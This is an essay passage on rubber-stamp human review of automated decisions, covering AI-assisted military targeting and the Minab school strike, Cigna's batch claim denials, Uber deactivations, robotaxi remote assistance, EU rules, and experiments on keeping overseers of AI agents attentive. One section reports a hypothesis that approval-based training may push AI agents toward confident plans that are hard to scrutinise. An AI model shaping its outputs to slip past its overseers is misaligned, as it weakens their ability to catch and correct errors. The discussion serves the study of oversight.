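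A thousand targets in 24 hours is one strike every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the targets. The attackers chose when to start the war, so their staff could have reviewed the first day's targets for weeks beforehand. They probably had less time for the next 12,000, which were struck at a rate of over 400 a day. The review time per target can be calculated for Lavender but not for these strikes, because no public source gives the number of reviewers.

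Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the head of US Central Command had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If commanders measure success by the number of targets struck, each refusal counts against the person who makes it, so refusing takes more courage.

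Maven was in use well before the war with Iran. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. In this case, Maven gave the commander another decision to make during the raid, about people whom nobody had been watching, without taking a decision away from anyone.

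In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) also examined early use of the technology in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that the technology had made strikes safer. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the rise, since harm can also increase when an army strikes more often or loosens its rules.

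### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Iranian officials cited in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report. Other counts differ somewhat, with Iranian state media putting the total at 168.

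The school was next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labeled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. The newspaper cited people briefed on the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* also reported that Central Command had relied on outdated data. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized by The Decoder, an American analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose the targets.

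The latest official findings came in September from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles and that the school was clearly identifiable. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. They also held that the failure to update the target database and confirm the building's identity went beyond negligence, and that the US struck it "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

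The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, although Reuters reported that the military's initial investigation found American forces likely responsible. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House denounced the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, and that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither reply, as AP quotes them, disputed the account of the target data. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor.

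Good evidence indicates that American missiles hit the school because an old record described it as part of a naval base, though this has not been officially admitted. The UN finding is limited as evidence about any overseer, because "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires and the experts attribute the recklessness to the United States. The finding doesn't show what the person who approved the target knew, or whether that person thought about who might be inside.

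### Whether AI had a part in it

Accounts of the software's role differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources who attribute the mistake to people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who were involved in the internal review, described a larger role for the software. They said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision.

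These accounts are more compatible than they sound. People failed to correct a record, the software may have turned that record into a recommendation, and somebody approved it. Petraeus is probably right that a person made the final call, but this is little evidence of how much judgment the call involved, and it may only identify who will end up as the moral crumple zone. It is still unknown whether anyone would have looked more closely if the same record had arrived without Maven.

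There is some reason to doubt it. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect that the building was not a military target. They could have found out by comparing recent satellite images with older ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, overwhelmed and within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error, and AI was not involved. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster.

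Speed might still have mattered at Minab. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The faster process removed a real check if analysts used to compare images during those hours, but if they spent the time copying coordinates between programs, keeping the slower process would not have saved the school. The Pentagon's investigators could find out which, because they can see how the analysts worked before Maven and with it.

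The evidence that policy removed a check is somewhat better. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon began a program in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica, which published the article, that the administration had also broadened the categories of targets and let lower-ranking officials authorize lethal force. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and developed an AI assistant to speed up their work. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and Bloomberg linked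 their absence partly to the staff cuts.

These cuts can't explain the bad record, which was probably at least ten years old by the time of the strike. The analyst's warning also went astray in 2019, long before the cuts. But the specialists' job was to ask who was in a building, and without them there were fewer people who might have discovered the mistake. Policy therefore probably contributed at Minab. The effects of tempo and of Maven remain unproven until the Pentagon publishes its investigators' findings.

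Even an officer who spent an hour on the target and cared deeply about civilians could have approved it, because everything on the screen described a naval facility. Her concern could have changed the decision only if it led her to ask for something not on the screen, such as a current photograph. A Reaper crew watching the building for a few school days would probably have seen children arrive. The people and machines together failed to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

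None of the people who approved the school at Minab as a target has spoken publicly. The evidence is about databases, staffing and missiles, so it can show that the review failed but not whether the reviewer was morally engaged. In the Lavender investigation, by contrast, officers described their own approvals.

### What the rules require of human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not set a minimum decision time or a maximum number of targets per person, and it does not require a person to approve every strike.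 American officials have defended the flexibility of "appropriate" by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A program that proposes targets for people to approve doesn't meet that definition. The laws of war still apply to every strike made with its help, but the directive's rules on autonomous weapons do little to ensure that whoever approves the proposals has time to read them.

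International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They later set up a group of experts to continue the work. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Many governments want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one.

Any international rules will have to define what counts as human judgment. If they require only that a person approve each target, an army could comply by giving an officer 20 seconds to confirm that the target is a man.

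## Court cases and inquiries about mass approval in civilian work

Governments still disagree about how much judgment an approval needs in war, but civilian courts have already had to decide, in health insurance and ride-hailing cases, whether someone who signs off on a computer's output has actually made a decision. For robotaxis, there are company disclosures and a federal investigation, but no comparable ruling so far.

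### Sixty thousand denials a month

In the fall of 2021, a Maryland doctor named Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test for vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter was signed by a Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that this medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

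The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment necessary. Software compares the list with the codes on a bill and pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that fifty claims took ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

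At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The director who turned down van Terheyden denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours, or one working week. Spending ten minutes on each denial would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the same two months. Unlike the Israeli army with Lavender's list, Cigna would have had to hire many people to do this.

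Cigna had a financial reason not to review each denial carefully. According to ProPublica, an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so it had been cheaper to pay for the tests without looking at the claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list of tests it could deny without careful review. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Because a careful review of each denial would have cost more than it saved, Cigna's practical choice was to pay or deny the claims without scrutiny, and it added the test to the list.

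Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was a simple process that used software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, to speed up payments. It said the process covered only about 50 low-cost procedures and that the review took place after treatment. According to Cigna, 94% of the claims were paid automatically, and the medical directors who reviewed the rest had no incentive to deny them. Cigna also said that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that those in its network should not bill patients for denied claims.

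Most of this concerns the harm a wrong denial does rather than how carefully anyone checked it. The 94% describes claims that no person had to judge. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software handled about five million claims in two months, but that total doesn't show whether a director would have noticed a mistaken denial. As for incentives, ProPublica reported that the directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

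Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency could hardly have been documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records, so reviewing a case individually doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either.

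According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee that questioned Cigna noted that patients on the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. Advance approval is a separate process from PxDx, but if PxDx appeals succeeded as often and patients appealed 5% of denials, appeals would reverse only 4% of denials, or 12,000 of the 300,000. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong. The 80% rate may not apply to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

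### A doctor who pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plain language of the plans did not let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

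The patients also relied on a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna gave much the same answer, and the court was again unpersuaded. The court added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' factual claims are true, so the ruling decides what it would mean in law if Cigna's doctors worked this way, not whether they did. Three of the six patients, including the woman the lawsuit is named after, had no case about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their claims had not been denied through it and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary.

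The court also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits for the time being, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. So, as with the wolf classifier, a denial can be correct even if no one exercised real judgment in making it.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". In the later *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides set out their positions, Cigna said that its directors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not give another.

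Cigna's position seems inconsistent to me. A doctor needs very little time to check whether two codes match, but she adds very little by doing so, and it is unclear why the plans promised her judgment if that check is all a claim requires. The codes also leave out too much to settle whether a particular patient needed a test. Van Terheyden's doctor ordered his test on a hunch about his persistent bone pain, which turned out to be right.

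No court has yet established what the directors did. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The trial is set for November 30, 2027.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand that a human intervene and hear their side.

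The rule applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company can avoid it by having a person make the decision. If any click counted as a human decision, the company could just pay someone to click. Courts and regulators therefore disregard a token human step. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule on April 4, 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only raised a signal, which a Risk team in Kraków then investigated by hand. A lower court had believed Uber and considered this process meaningful human intervention. According to De Clercq's summary of that ruling, the team relied on internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

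The appeal court wanted evidence that the team worked as Uber described. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a warning and a temporary block, and used the conversation to decide whether to close their accounts permanently. According to WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The summary ends with the opposite conclusion, apparently carried over from the lower court. But the EU agency Eurofound and Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, both confirm that the appeal court rejected Uber's argument.

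With the human step discounted, the decisions were solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied, as did the drivers' right to an explanation under other articles. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind the decisions and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold all of it. In October 2023, Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply.

Both courts examined the same procedure, but the first asked how it was supposed to work, while the second asked Uber to prove that it worked that way. The Israeli military's reply about Lavender described what its directives require, so it would probably have satisfied the first court but not the second.

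Even so, the appeal court found a lack of proof. It did not find that the staff in Kraków ignored the files, and they may have read every one and agreed with the software. But a driver accused of taking a detour to inflate a fare may know about a closed road that isn't in the file, so a reviewer who never asks him lacks information that could change her mind. Requiring two employees to agree would not supply that information. It gives each of them a veto, but Cymek's experiments suggest that each may also check less because the other is checking.

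The court's ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, is less relevant to token review. WageIndicator describes a dispute over Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. The court treated these as automated decisions in their own right. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company can therefore fall under the rule even if an employee formally makes the final decision, provided that she mostly follows the score.

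The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers its systems flagged for suspected fraud, and the authority said a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals.

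The suspensions resemble an arrangement with a human on the loop. A driver suspended on Friday night and cleared on Monday has lost a weekend's income, even if the reviewer was careful. The foundation WIE International has also brought a collective claim alleging that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, so that case may have no reviewer to assess.

### Remote staff and a school bus

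Cigna's directors and Uber's fraud team each handled a stream of cases from one system. Remote staff for robotaxis more closely resemble someone overseeing many agents, because each may have to help dozens of cars. When a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question and its camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant answers, but the car's software still does the driving.

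Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time.

The ratio of cars to assistants means little without the share of time each car needs help. At 3%, twenty cars would keep an assistant busy for 60% of her shift. Forty-three such cars would need 1.3 assistants, so Waymo's ratio works only if its cars need less help or many are parked. An assistant with 43 cars that rarely need help may have more time for each request than one with fifteen that need it often.

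The clearest mistake to have been investigated happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, although the signals were on, and the car drove past the bus. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its signals on because children may be crossing the road.

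The car had been cautious and the assistant told it, in effect, that it could go, so this was not automation bias. Nor was it a ritual approval in the usual sense, because she had the power to keep the car where it was and her answer changed what happened. She may have misread the image, hurried or answered out of habit, but a preliminary report does not determine the cause. She was also asked to identify an object, not to judge whether driving on was safe. Someone who answers such questions all day could come to treat them as labeling pictures, though any adult who thinks about a school bus knows why its signals matter.

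Like the reports of lost files, one investigated case can't show how often assistants get such answers wrong.

### Four tests and the EU's AI Act

The two court rulings rely on four kinds of evidence that a person made the decision. Some of these overlap with the requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out what human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems must make possible.

| Test | Cigna ruling | Uber ruling | Article 14 |
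|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 1.2 seconds, if true, is too short even for oversight | Not the issue | No minimum |
| Information seen | Patients allege that doctors never opened their files | The team did not hear from the drivers | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Authority to overturn | Pushing the button is not deciding | Human control must be more than a token | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output |
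| Use of that authority | Not yet examined | Uber offered no examples or numbers | No set rate or record of overrides |

Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer can do, whereas the Amsterdam court asked what the reviewers had done. A company could build a screen with clear explanations and a working override, and its staff could still approve everything in a second. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That helps, but it doesn't limit how many decisions each person handles.

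Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber also required two people to agree, but its procedure still failed in court. Separate confirmation should work better than joint sign-off, as long as neither person knows what the other decided.

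The Act would not cover all three settings. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that helps to dismiss or manage workers, so a system like Uber's would qualify. For health insurance, the list includes assessing risks and setting prices, but not denying claims. Simple code matching may not count as AI under the Act, so Cigna's insistence that PxDx involves no AI would matter there, but not under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to automated processing of any kind. Road vehicles mostly fall under separate safety laws.

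Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For now, European drivers who want to challenge a review that was only a formality have to rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

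### What a log of clicks leaves out

None of the four tests depends on whether the reviewer cared. That makes sense in law, because a court can check how long a doctor spent on a claim more easily than how she felt about it, and a patient is no better off if the doctor felt bad when she signed off.

In 1.2 seconds, a Cigna doctor can't have considered who the patient was or what a $350 bill would mean to him. But she might have judged the system as a whole earlier. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, told ProPublica that everyone stands to gain when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. A director could click through a batch with a clear conscience because she had thought about that and agreed, or because she had never thought about it, and the spreadsheet would show the same number in either case.

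Others could have felt that someone else was responsible. A former executive said that his colleagues thought the process might fall into a "legal gray zone", so they sent it to the legal department, which approved it. After that, a director with doubts could have told herself that the lawyers had settled the matter and that any patient with a good case would appeal. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility, though we don't know that any director reasoned this way.

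At least one doctor seems to have stayed engaged. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients and that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. "It was very frustrating," one said. People are usually frustrated by missing information only when they want to use it, so this doctor may have cared about the decisions while having little chance to make them.

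The lawyers now questioning Cigna's witnesses could ask the directors what they thought they were deciding when they signed a batch. The directors' answers would be more informative than the spreadsheet, but they would be answering at least four years after they signed, while their employer is being sued over those sign-offs.

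## Trials of ways to keep scrutiny real

If the job itself leads reviewers to approve everything within a second or two, anyone hired to replace them will soon do the same. Psychologists, engineers and government advisers have proposed many ways to redesign the job, but researchers have tested only some of them, mostly on people who checked a single machine for about an hour. The researchers usually counted errors and rarely asked whether participants felt more responsible.

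### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare occasions when she has to step in. A programmer who now approves code instead of writing it may slowly forget how to judge it and begin to treat a fluent summary as a sign of good work.

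Mitchell and her coauthors also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents by whether users approve of their actions. Tired overseers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so training may favor such plans, which are harder to scrutinize, even if nobody intends it. They present the loop as a possibility and have no data showing that it has occurred.

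The evidence for fading skills is better, but most of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who oversaw agents. The paper cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) comes closer to oversight. It looked at Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. Other things may have changed at the clinics in the meantime, but Bainbridge would have expected the drop.

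Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, mostly from research on other kinds of work, but tested none of them. One of their own ideas is to track whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. That would come unusually close to measuring whether she cares about the outcome.

### Answering for how one checks

People may skip checks because nobody will ask about them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what can happen when a reliable computer makes checking seem unnecessary. Eighty students flew short simulated flights and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

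Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it. But on the twelve events where the aid failed, they got fewer than six right, while students without it got almost all of them right. An employer who looked only at the overall score would have seen an improvement and missed these failures. Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

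In the 2000 flight-simulator study that Cummings cites, Skitka and two colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A smaller experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a similar result. In it, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes unless the experimenters held them accountable.

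Professionals reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed airline-style accountability demands on pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits, and the pilots' performance did not significantly change. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies checked more and made fewer errors, though the experimenters couldn't induce either the feeling or the checking. The pilots may have developed their sense of accountability over years of training. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, so careful pilots may also simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

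Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people chose between job applicants using a computerized dashboard. Warning some participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but reminding others that the decision was their responsibility did not.

Accountability can also backfire. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out that people who anticipate what a third party would prefer sometimes make worse decisions. An overseer whose boss admires the agents may find an approval easier to defend than a refusal. Asking her to explain her process reduces this danger because, whatever the result, she has to describe what she checked and whom she thought the action might affect. In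 *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins told half of their 40 participants to expect to justify their strategy in a task with an AI agent. These participants shared more resources with the agent, which suggests that the expectation changed their behavior, but the experiment had no dangerous actions to catch.

The main drawback of making overseers justify their decisions is the time it takes. If twelve agents together send 120 requests an hour and the overseer spends two minutes justifying each answer, she needs four hours of writing for each hour of requests. An employer could instead ask her to justify a random 2% of her decisions, which would take about five minutes an hour. This should work as long as she can't tell in advance which decisions she will have to explain, and somebody reads the explanations. Accountability has reduced errors among students, but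 no trial has shown that it makes overseers feel more responsible for the people affected.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Even a conscientious reviewer can be swayed by an answer she has already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. BrainFacts reports that when an AI system gave radiologists a wrong result, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among those with little or moderate experience, and from nearly 80% to 45% among the very experienced. A radiologist who has already written down her own reading at least has something to compare with the machine's.

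*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once. The others used one of three designs, which made them answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately. The main result combines the three designs, so it doesn't show how much answering first helped by itself. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the designs than other people did.

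*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) later tested the effect of judging first on its own, with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This looks more like attachment to their own answers than better judgment. Surprisingly, answering first did not make them slower.

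Whether it helps to have people judge before they see the machine's answer may depend on why they defer to machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations: people use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut, and they trust the machine too much. Judging first takes away the shortcut, but someone who thinks the machine knows better will still change her answer to match. Making the machine's reasoning look less complete might help her more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a paper in which giving people only part of the AI's explanation reduced overreliance.

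An overseer of software agents usually can't predict which command an agent should run next, since she delegated the task to avoid working that out. But before she sees the agent's recommendation, she could answer the narrower questions of whose data the action will affect and whether anyone can undo it. That would direct her attention to the people affected rather than the code. It might also make her feel more like the author of the decision, as the players in the ghost game did when they chose the direction themselves. This is still a guess, because neither Buçinca's experiment nor the one with veterinary radiologists was designed to measure felt responsibility.

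### Planting bad cases

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun or a knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener clears or flags the bag, a message tells her that the weapon was fake and whether she caught it. Her supervisor can see how many of these weapons she has caught, which an approval log can't show. Screeners also get some practice with targets they would otherwise almost never see, which matters because people tend to overlook rare targets.

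Such practice has helped in laboratory experiments. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Participants then remained more willing to report a target after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They missed fewer targets because they required less evidence to report one, so an overseer trained this way would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

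*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a refinement in which an organization gives reviewers old cases, with plenty of time and resources, to establish the right answers. It then measures how many of the same problems reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how many they miss because of the workload. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed case should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

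Measuring each reviewer's catch rate takes many planted cases. If one reviewer stops 60% of harmful requests and another stops 40%, an employer would have to show each of them about 100 planted cases to tell them apart reliably. If one request in a hundred is planted, each reviewer would have to check 10,000 requests, which takes about two working weeks at 120 an hour. An employer with many agents could manage this, but one that plants a single case a month would get results that mostly reflect chance. Repeated plants would also show whether a few reviewers are excellent despite a low average, which Anthropic's study of testers couldn't show.

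Planting harmful requests as tests may change what reviewers think they are doing. If one real request in a thousand is harmful and one in a hundred is planted, ten of every eleven harmful requests a reviewer sees are tests. She may come to refuse them to get a good score, without thinking about anyone who could be hurt. That is fine as long as she also catches the real ones. But if the planted cases all look alike, she will learn to spot them, and her score will rise while her catch rate for real dangers stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that employers may use the records for surveillance. Planted cases can raise catch rates in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that they make people feel more responsible.

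### Limits on load, rotation and separate roles

Better habits won't help an overseer who has 1.2 seconds for each decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organizations set a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

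Capping the number of agents per overseer is expensive. With a cap of seven, a company would need 15 overseers for 100 agents. Few companies will pay for that unless somebody shows that it prevents harm, and no trial has yet compared how many dangerous actions overseers of agents catch with and without a cap.

The closest evidence suggests that the kind of load matters. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them about things like overdue tests. The more reminders clinicians received, the less likely they were to act on one, especially if they had already received it for the same patient. The amount of other work made no clear difference. The study was not an experiment, but it implies that employers should first remove repetitive prompts, which costs much less than hiring.

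Rotation addresses fatigue and fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Unassisted work would be slower, but it would give the programmer practice at writing the code she has to judge. Rotation also has a less obvious moral drawback. The drone crews Lee interviewed came to see their targets as people by watching them for weeks. Someone who takes over twelve video feeds for an hour will be fresher than the person she relieves, but she won't know the daily routines of the people she is watching, such as when a man collects his daughter.

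Another proposal is to separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. A programmer with a deadline wants her agent to finish, and Cigna's medical directors received scorecards on how fast they cleared their cases. An independent reviewer has less reason to approve but knows less about the task. If the programmer keeps checking too, each may leave the checking to the other, as Cymek's participants did when they had a partner. No trial of rotation or separate roles has measured what overseers of agents catch or how responsible they feel.

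### Leaving only morally serious decisions to people

Another approach is to give people fewer decisions, chosen by what is at stake. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this in a simulation based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a firefighting robot. Each of their 72 participants supervised a software agent as it searched a burning 14-office building for victims. For each difficult choice, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone, the agent estimated how morally sensitive the choice was on a scale from 0 to 6. It decided the less sensitive cases itself and passed the others to the participant, who could also take over any decision the agent had kept.

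The estimates came from formulas. Firefighters had said which features mattered, and 54 other people had rated example situations. For a rescue in which the temperature was above the safety limit and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

A rescue with 40 minutes left scores 4.47, and one with 20 minutes left scores 5.47. Every participant worked once with a cautious agent, which handed them any decision scoring above 3.5, and once with a more independent agent, which handed them only decisions scoring above 5. The cautious agent would therefore have left both rescues to the participant, while the independent one would have decided the first itself. Overall, the cautious agent gave people 71% of the decisions and the independent one 19%.

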